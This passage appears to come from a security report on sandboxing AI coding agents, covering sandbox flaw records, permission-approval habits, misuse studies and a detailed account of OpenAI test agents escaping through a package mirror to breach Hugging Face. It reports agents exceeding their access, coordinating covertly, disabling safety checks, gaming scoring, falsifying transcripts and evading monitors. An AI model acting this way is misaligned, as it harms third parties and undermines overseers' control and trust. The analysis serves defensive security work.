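| e2b, on Firecracker | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox, on libkrun | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Current |
| Daytona, on runc | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
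| arrakis, on Cloud Hypervisor | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |

The escape class includes flaws that could contribute to an escape even if nobody has demonstrated a complete one. The first column also needs careful reading, because a reachable kernel feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM a program's requests go to the microVM's own kernel before anything reaches the host.

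Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not combine the measures into an overall ranking, because operators face different risks. Their results also show that a single measure would mislead. Firecracker's filter allows only 55 kinds of system call to the host, the tightest limit they measured, yet both of its recent flaws were in the escape class. A small attack surface reduces the code an attacker can reach, but that code can still contain serious mistakes.

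How quickly users got patches depended far more on the products than on their engines. Firecracker's and Cloud Hypervisor's developers released every fix on the day they announced the flaw, and runc's did so in 15 of 16 cases. For four recent flaws, gVisor's developers released fixes five to fifteen months before the flaws became public. But a fix protects users only once their product includes it. Arrakis had stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025 and missed twelve releases, which included fixes for both Cloud Hypervisor flaws in the table.

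Daytona, by contrast, received runc's fixes promptly but started containers in a privileged mode that disabled several of Linux's usual protections. Operators could not add five of the seven protections in the study without changing Daytona's source code. Neither the type of engine nor its record of flaws would have revealed the weaknesses in arrakis and Daytona.

The study tested only default settings on one server and assumed that an operator was running untrusted code on its own machines. It left out attacks between customers who share a machine, attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not try to break out of any of the sandboxes, and they could not account for companies' private testing.

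*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published in November for Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Microsandbox is the only product in both studies, so their results can't be combined into one ranking.

### Mature components and custom code

In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", after its network proxy failed while its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable.

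Several other cases fit this pattern. The start-up flaws in Claude Code were in Anthropic's own handling of project settings. Antigravity's weakness was in the rules Google had written for Seatbelt, not in Seatbelt's enforcement of them. None of gVisor's three flaws in the two-year record was classed as an escape.

Most of Pillar's findings fit less neatly. Git, Docker and editor extensions are mature programs, and they mostly worked as designed. Their designers had assumed that someone the developer trusted would write the project's settings. The weakness appeared when a company combined these programs with an agent that reads strangers' text and can write files. Replacing custom code with older software wouldn't have helped, because the older software was part of the problem.

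Some cases contradict the lesson as a general rule. Runc is more than ten years old and very widely used, yet it had four escape-class flaws in two years. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had three between them, and a contestant broke ESXi at Pwn2Own. The Cowork flaw on macOS required both a bug in the mature Linux kernel and Anthropic's own decision to connect the virtual machine to so much of the Mac. The hypervisor did not fail in that case, so Anthropic's narrower statement about the components it named still holds.

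Mature boundaries seem harder to break. Pwn2Own paid $40,000 for the first new flaw in Codex but offered $250,000 for an escape from Hyper-V, the Microsoft hypervisor that isolates Cowork on Windows. Prizes also reflect how much damage a flaw could do, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty. A team is right to review its own code first, but it should also limit what an attacker would gain from a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor, and update both promptly.

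### Why counts of flaws don't measure safety

The number of flaws on record depends on how many people have looked. Five teams attacked Codex at Pwn2Own and two attacked Cursor. Pillar's series covered Codex and Cursor but not Claude Code, so Claude Code's absence from the findings is not evidence that it is more secure. Microsandbox's engine, libkrun, has no published flaws, but it has no public programme of automated testing either. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave it out of their ranking of flaw records because zero reports may only mean that nobody has searched.

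Prize money and contest capacity also affect the count. Researchers have more reason to study products that contests offer large prizes for hacking. Trend Micro writes that Pwn2Own received a record number of submissions and had to be selective, and that an unusual number of contestants withdrew. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026), the contest ran out of room because staff have to test every entry live. The results therefore leave out some working attacks.

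Companies also differ in what they count as a flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found a way around Cowork's isolation and network limits on Windows. Anthropic did not accept it as a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be able to run code on the user's computer. Another company might have issued an advisory for the same report. At the other extreme, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 entries in two years, partly because its developers routinely assign public identifiers after fixing bugs.

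Databases can rate the severity of the same flaw differently. One flaw in Cloud Hypervisor scores 7.2 out of 10 ("high") in GitHub's database and 9.1 ("critical") in the official public record. The two entries differ only in whether they list the flaw as exploitable over a network.

A long record of disclosed flaws can also be a sign of careful work, since a company that invites reports and publishes its fixes will have a longer one than a company that does neither. A team choosing a sandbox can learn more from how quickly a product adopted its engine's last few fixes than from the number of flaws, because users remain exposed until the product adopts a fix.

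## What usage data, misuse reports and surveys show

Even a flawless sandbox protects only the developers who use it. Usage data, surveys and public accident reports give some idea of how developers set up their agents and what goes wrong, though much of this evidence comes from companies that sell agents or security products.

### How often users approve, and how many stop the questions

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic had reported 93%, but the two figures may cover different groups of users, so they don't establish a trend.

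A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to say no. But a plan is written in ordinary language and comes up once, while a day's work can bring dozens or hundreds of permission prompts.

Many users choose to skip some permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

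The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, writes that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

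Suppose the developer with the failing login test gets tired of approving the Python test script and tells Claude Code to allow any Python command. The rule checks only how the command begins, but what the command does depends on the program Python runs, which the agent may have just written. That program can read and delete files, contact servers and start other programs. Without a sandbox, the rule therefore lets the agent do nearly everything the developer's account can do, and a separate rule against deleting files offers little protection.

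According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node.js that runs code. It is unclear whether these are shares of all command-line users, in which case almost everyone who has written a rule has a very broad one, or only of users who have written a rule, in which case about half do.

Permission files in public repositories provide a partial outside check on Anthropic's figures. UpGuard (2026), a security company, analysed 18,470 Claude Code permission files that developers had uploaded to GitHub and reports that one in five developers had let coding agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. According to BriefGlance's *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Coding Tools Unrestricted Access*, 14.5% of the files allowed any Python code and 14.4% allowed any Node.js code. These shares may be lower than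 Anthropic's because each file covers a single project and one user can have many projects. UpGuard describes the files as private, so developers who published them may be unusually careless.

### Written rules that nothing enforces

Developers also write security rules in plain language in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public examples to find out how many of these rules Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. Claude Code can enforce a rule never to publish a package by blocking the publishing command, but it has no built-in control for a rule never to put customers' secrets in logs, because someone or something has to judge what counts as a secret.

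Only 4.4% of the security rules had a control that covered them completely, and about 16% did under the loosest standard. Teams may enforce some of the others with their own scripts, which Yan did not examine. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the files, and Claude Code doesn't show the developer which ones it will enforce.

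### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

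In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, which is a stricter limit than many developers' settings impose. For example, on a laptop without a sandbox, a rule that allows any Python command gives the agent access to any sensitive file the developer can open. The survey and the usage data cover different people, but some developers have probably granted access that they would refuse if a prompt described it plainly.

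Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect how many problems they hear about. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

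Both surveys relied on volunteers, recruited partly through social media. *From Delegation to Action Approval* discarded 380 of 583 submissions, including duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few from bots. The percentages are therefore rough, and respondents may overstate how carefully they read.

### Fewer prompts, and who uses a sandbox

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic described the reduction as safe but published no figures on harm. The number of prompts measures how often developers are interrupted and cannot establish safety, since switching off every prompt would also end the interruptions but leave developers less protected.

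Whether 84% fewer prompts makes an agent safer depends on what the agent can now do without asking. The missing prompts were mostly unnecessary if the sandbox keeps the agent away from passwords and unapproved servers, but some might have been useful if the agent can still delete a week of unsaved work in the project folder. Fewer prompts might also help people concentrate on the rest, although testers in Anthropic's approval experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

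A small survey by Prasakis, who built the SideKernel sandbox, suggests that most people who use coding agents don't sandbox them. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and 26 of those (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox. Another 7 had given up on sandboxing, and 35 had never tried it.

The 33 current and former sandbox users most often complained about having to set up their tools and logins again (8 people), getting network connections to work (8) and sharing files with the host (7). Six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, 11 knew of no good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too hard.

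Prasakis recruited informally, through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis thinks sandbox use is probably lower among developers in general. However, use among the participants may have been higher than they reported. Seven people who said they had never used a sandbox also said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient, so some of them may have been using one without counting it as a sandbox.

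### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

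Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found that the share was lower in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 357 harmless ones in manual mode and 976 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

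The grading could also favour auto mode. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier's most common mistake was to read too much consent into a vague request. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will count some of the harm that the classifier let through as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved more systems where serious damage was possible. But auto mode users may have given their agents longer tasks, with more opportunities for harm. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but a trial that assigned the mode at random would provide much stronger evidence.

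### What 290 misuse reports have in common

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses. "YOLO mode" is a common nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. Many had more than one cause:

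| Cause | Reports, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The harness's safeguards failed to stop the action | 147 |
| Fixed rules allowed too much, or blocked so much that users turned them off | 130 |
| The model did something the user hadn't intended | 130 |
| The user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| The model didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The approval prompt didn't make the command's effects clear | 31 |
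| Prompt injection | 21 |

Ordinary mistakes greatly outnumber prompt injections. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. In 28 reports, the harness had removed the user's instruction from the agent's prompt while shortening a long session, so no model could have followed it.

Of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. A sandbox might have prevented much of that harm, but most of the other reports concerned files the agent needed write access to. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss. The agent usually carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so its account of a task is a poor way to find out about damage.

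People are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a small mistake, and popular products attract more reports. The 290 reports therefore can't show how often agents cause damage or which product is safest. Zhong and colleagues labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

### Reviewing changes before they become permanent

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux, to let agents work without constant approval while keeping their mistakes reversible. It works in three steps:

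1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent continues as if the change had happened.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own work.

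Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. The prompt shows the file's name, which is easier for the user to judge than a long command.

In 11 test projects, Zhong and colleagues hid destructive effects in routine commands, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code by itself went ahead in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but YoloFS still held them for the user's review. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced permission requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it.

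The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were easy to spot. Nobody tested whether real users would notice them among hundreds of legitimate edits, and people who approve prompts without reading them might accept a list of changes just as quickly. Still, YoloFS lets users decide once, when the effects are known, instead of many times based on guesses.

### Anthropic's internal incident log

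Besides the deleted branches, the uploaded token and the attempted database changes, Anthropic gives other examples adapted from its internal log of agents' misbehaviour. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Another agent tried to put a script on an outside code-sharing site to get help with debugging. A third retried a deployment with the safety check turned off after the check had failed.

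In August, Anthropic described three more cases in which auto mode blocked an agent's actions. One agent that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public site. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of GPUs. The third had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control.

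All of these agents were trying to finish a task, and most already had enough access to do serious damage. In the billing case, the agent was instead about to give someone else too much access. Anthropic chose these examples to explain and promote auto mode, and it hasn't published the size of the log or the number of sessions behind it.

### How convenience widens access, and what defaults can change

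A narrow permission slows the developer down whenever the agent needs more access, while a broad one causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Developers who have granted broad access rarely have an obvious moment to revoke it. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Defaults determine what is left when users lose patience. Zhong and colleagues compared the standard settings of six agents:

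| Agent | Changes to project files | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks first | Off unless the user enables it |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | Off unless the user enables it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks first | Off unless the user enables it |
| Codex | Allows | On, but may offer to run a command outside it |
| Cursor | Allows | On, but may offer to run a command outside it |
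| OpenCode | Allows | None |

With the first three tools, a user who switched off the prompts had no sandbox as a backup. Codex and Cursor prompted users less often and relied more on the sandbox, although repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox can lead people to disable it. OpenCode had neither prompts nor a sandbox for work inside the project, though *Harness Engineering* (2026) notes that OpenCode does prompt users before reading files that commonly hold passwords or reaching outside the project folder.

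Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as Claude Code's default for interactive terminal sessions. In that mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to allow any Python command, so the classifier checks those commands even if the user hasn't revoked the rules. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were bypassing permission checks altogether. The classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

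A new default mainly affects people who never chose a setting. Turning sandboxes on by default should help, since most people in Prasakis's survey who had never used one hadn't considered it. A new default does less for users who have deliberately turned protection off. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, users who had already chosen another starting mode kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. Developers who had set every session to start without prompts could keep that setting unless an administrator had disabled the mode.

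## The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment

Companies, like individual developers, sometimes turn safeguards off. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models with some of their usual safeguards disabled, to measure their full hacking ability. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them. Agents running on the models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

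The public record of the escape is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. It covers the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and does not check OpenAI's account of its defences or its response. Most of what is known about how each layer of defence performed therefore comes from OpenAI.

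### The environment and the agents

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Each agent worked in a container inside a virtual machine, without a direct internet connection. The agents could install software from a package mirror, an internal copy of public package registries. OpenAI ran this mirror on Artifactory, a JFrog product. The mirror could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many of the agents' containers logged in to it with the same credential.

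OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on the mirror. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack was pointless because most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

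### What happened to each layer

| Layer | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Two agents gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around it | Failed, and other agents bypassed it through the mirror |
| Virtual machine | OpenAI reports no escape from it during the tests | Bypassed through the mirror |
| Outbound network block | It refused a direct connection | Held, then bypassed through the mirror |
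| Package mirror | Agents found several unknown flaws in it | Failed |
| Shared credential | Agents used it to exchange messages and gain wider rights | Failed |
| Monitoring | It raised alerts before and after the break-in, but none that OpenAI lists during it | Worked in part |
| Human response | Staff let one run continue and restarted the tests after a compromise | Failed until 19 July |

On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained administrator rights on the surrounding virtual machine. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but the block on outbound connections stopped it. Defence in depth had worked as intended up to this point, but the agent then got out through the mirror.

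Other agents had been reaching the internet through the mirror since the day before, and OpenAI doesn't report that they had to break out of a container first. A stronger container would not have stopped them. The network block also worked as configured, but permission to contact the mirror let the agents do anything they could make the mirror do, as with the approved domain in Claude Cowork.

The mirror failed to keep agents from leaving messages and from reaching the internet. Wijk and colleagues point out that its software isn't explicitly designed to keep users apart, and that agents could leave messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages. Any narrower permissions on the mirror would have stopped them from installing packages. Reaching the internet was harder and required previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI hadn't found when it tested the sandbox beforehand.

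The shared credential made the problem worse. In May, agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw, and in June they used it as a starting point for gaining administrator rights over the mirror. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs in early July, but agents soon set up another message board on the rebuilt mirror, this time without logging in.

The container, the network block and the credential were separate mechanisms, but all three depended on the mirror to keep agents apart and offline. Multiplying their failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk.

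The decision to measure the models' full ability was another common cause, because it removed several safeguards at once. The tests ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its released models, or Codex's Auto-review. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in much of its internal coding work and many training runs, but had not extended this monitoring to these tests.

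### What the monitoring missed

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. But OpenAI lists no alerts between 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 19 July, a period that included the whole break-in at Hugging Face. The 19 July alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face.

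OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were misleading in places, because the agent appeared to run a different command from the one it had run. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be true, because an unaltered log can still contain a misleading command. Investigators therefore need records from the operating system and network as well as the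 agent's own transcript.

### The missed chances to stop

The first signs came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't reach the linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to get internet access through the mirror. It failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed forbidden internet access, but the significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the later incident. Before OpenAI disclosed that its staff had noticed, Willison wrote that he could see how a company might overlook a few agents leaving messages on a package server.

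The clearest chance came on 27 June, when monitoring detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the mirror to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the mirror the day before and kept them for another eight days.

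Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use made the mirror crash. While restoring it on 5 July, responders discovered that someone had taken it over. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and built a new mirror. Their leaders did not yet understand how important the agents' communication was. The repair had fixed one flaw but left the mirror able to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were online again.

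The response was slow even on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of one of the mirror's containers, then gained administrator rights over a research cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. A monitoring tool is less independent of the systems it monitors if an intruder can find its credentials on them.

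OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it was unclear who should respond and how. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Hugging Face's defences and response

The agents entered Hugging Face with users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, then exploited previously unknown flaws in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

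Narrow permissions at Hugging Face stopped some of this, but only where the agents could not reach broader credentials. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential for a single machine, and Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for secrets and for information about the wider cluster. Another agent found a stored credential for the tool that manages access to the clusters, which gave it the equivalent of administrator rights. Agents also found credentials for the company's private network and used them to get past the network limits around its code.

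Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) says that outside forensic specialists also helped the company. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

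On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. It is unclear how much Hugging Face's containment shortened the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not establish why.

### What OpenAI changed

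From 20 July, OpenAI required all jobs in the affected research environment to run in microVMs and initially denied them any outbound connection. It also blocked access to the mirror and later removed it from the environment. The microVMs dealt with the containers' weakness, but removing the mirror closed the route the agents had used.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes other changes that followed in August, including a two-week pause in one kind of training and network controls designed so that a single compromise can't open a path to the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. When staff receive a severe alert, they must now pause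 the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the run could continue unless staff had a reason to stop it.

An incident on 20 September tested these changes. An agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the run was still slow. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

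OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It then used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The findings, published later that month in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. MicroVMs improve on the old containers, but they evidently need other layers around them.

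In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company applies defence in depth from training to release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a separate boundary around the whole cluster. It monitors everything these models produce and automatically stops the job if it detects that one has reached the internet.

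OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and that also halts the output if the system itself breaks down. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function. It should prevent another delay like September's, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff decided to let the run continue.

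### Independent controls or less access

OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls, because capable agents will find the flaw in any single one. Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considers the failure much more ordinary. Every agent could reach a shared component that had network access, which Horatau calls "just bad design". Browser designers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break the sandbox, and Horatau argues that OpenAI should have assumed the same.

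OpenAI's defence is that some jobs needed to install packages, but those jobs didn't need a mirror that could contact the internet while they were running. OpenAI could have stocked the mirror in advance and then disconnected it, or put the packages in the containers before the tests began. This takes work, and agents would sometimes find a package missing. But OpenAI eventually removed the mirror, which shows that its research could continue without it. The company does report that its new security measures as a whole caused great cost and delay.

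Horatau's criticism is persuasive when applied to the July escape. Extra layers would have added little protection if each had made the same exception for the mirror. Removing the mirror's internet connection would have closed that route, whatever flaws its software contained.

September's incident supports OpenAI's conclusion, because an agent found an unintended gap even though the mirror was gone. A team can remove unneeded access it knows about, but it needs independent layers to block the routes it doesn't know about. After the incident, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, so a gap in one should no longer be enough for an agent to get through.

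### What carries over to ordinary development

Unlike a developer's agent, the July models had reduced safeguards, instructions to hack, and far more time to think than OpenAI's products allow. In later experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that giving models the harness and standing instructions of its released products made them over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. It also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it checked.

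These are preliminary results from OpenAI's tests of its own products, and the company already knew what kind of attack to look for. A hundredfold reduction also matters less when many agents share what they find. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and one could have been enough to find a way out.

The early signs in May are more relevant to ordinary work, because those agents weren't being tested on hacking. One needed files for a spreadsheet, and another was looking for a missing protein database. In another training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no function for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time. Each agent lacked something its task required, as also happens when an agent repairing a login test can't install a package.

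Davidovich and colleagues likewise found that coding agents rarely gave up early when restrictions blocked them. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. Developers can tell their agents that reporting a failure is acceptable, although nobody has measured how much this would have helped in July.

In July OpenAI described a separate case in which a long-running model in everyday use inside the company deliberately worked around a security scanner, through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

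Many companies' build systems have the same weakness as OpenAI's test environment, a shared service that connects jobs that should be separate. At Cline and TanStack it was a cache, and at OpenAI it was the mirror. A team can give each job its own credential for the mirror, prevent jobs from triggering outside connections through it, and keep the monitoring system's credentials somewhere else. It should also test whether a job that is only supposed to install packages can leave anything behind for other jobs, since OpenAI's agents could.

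OpenAI's strictest measures are harder to copy, because a coding agent usually needs a network and real code to be useful. OpenAI faces the same problem when its staff start using a new model. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring, and it generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-review. Most of those safeguards were missing from the July tests, so the incident is little evidence of how well they would contain a persistent agent in ordinary use.
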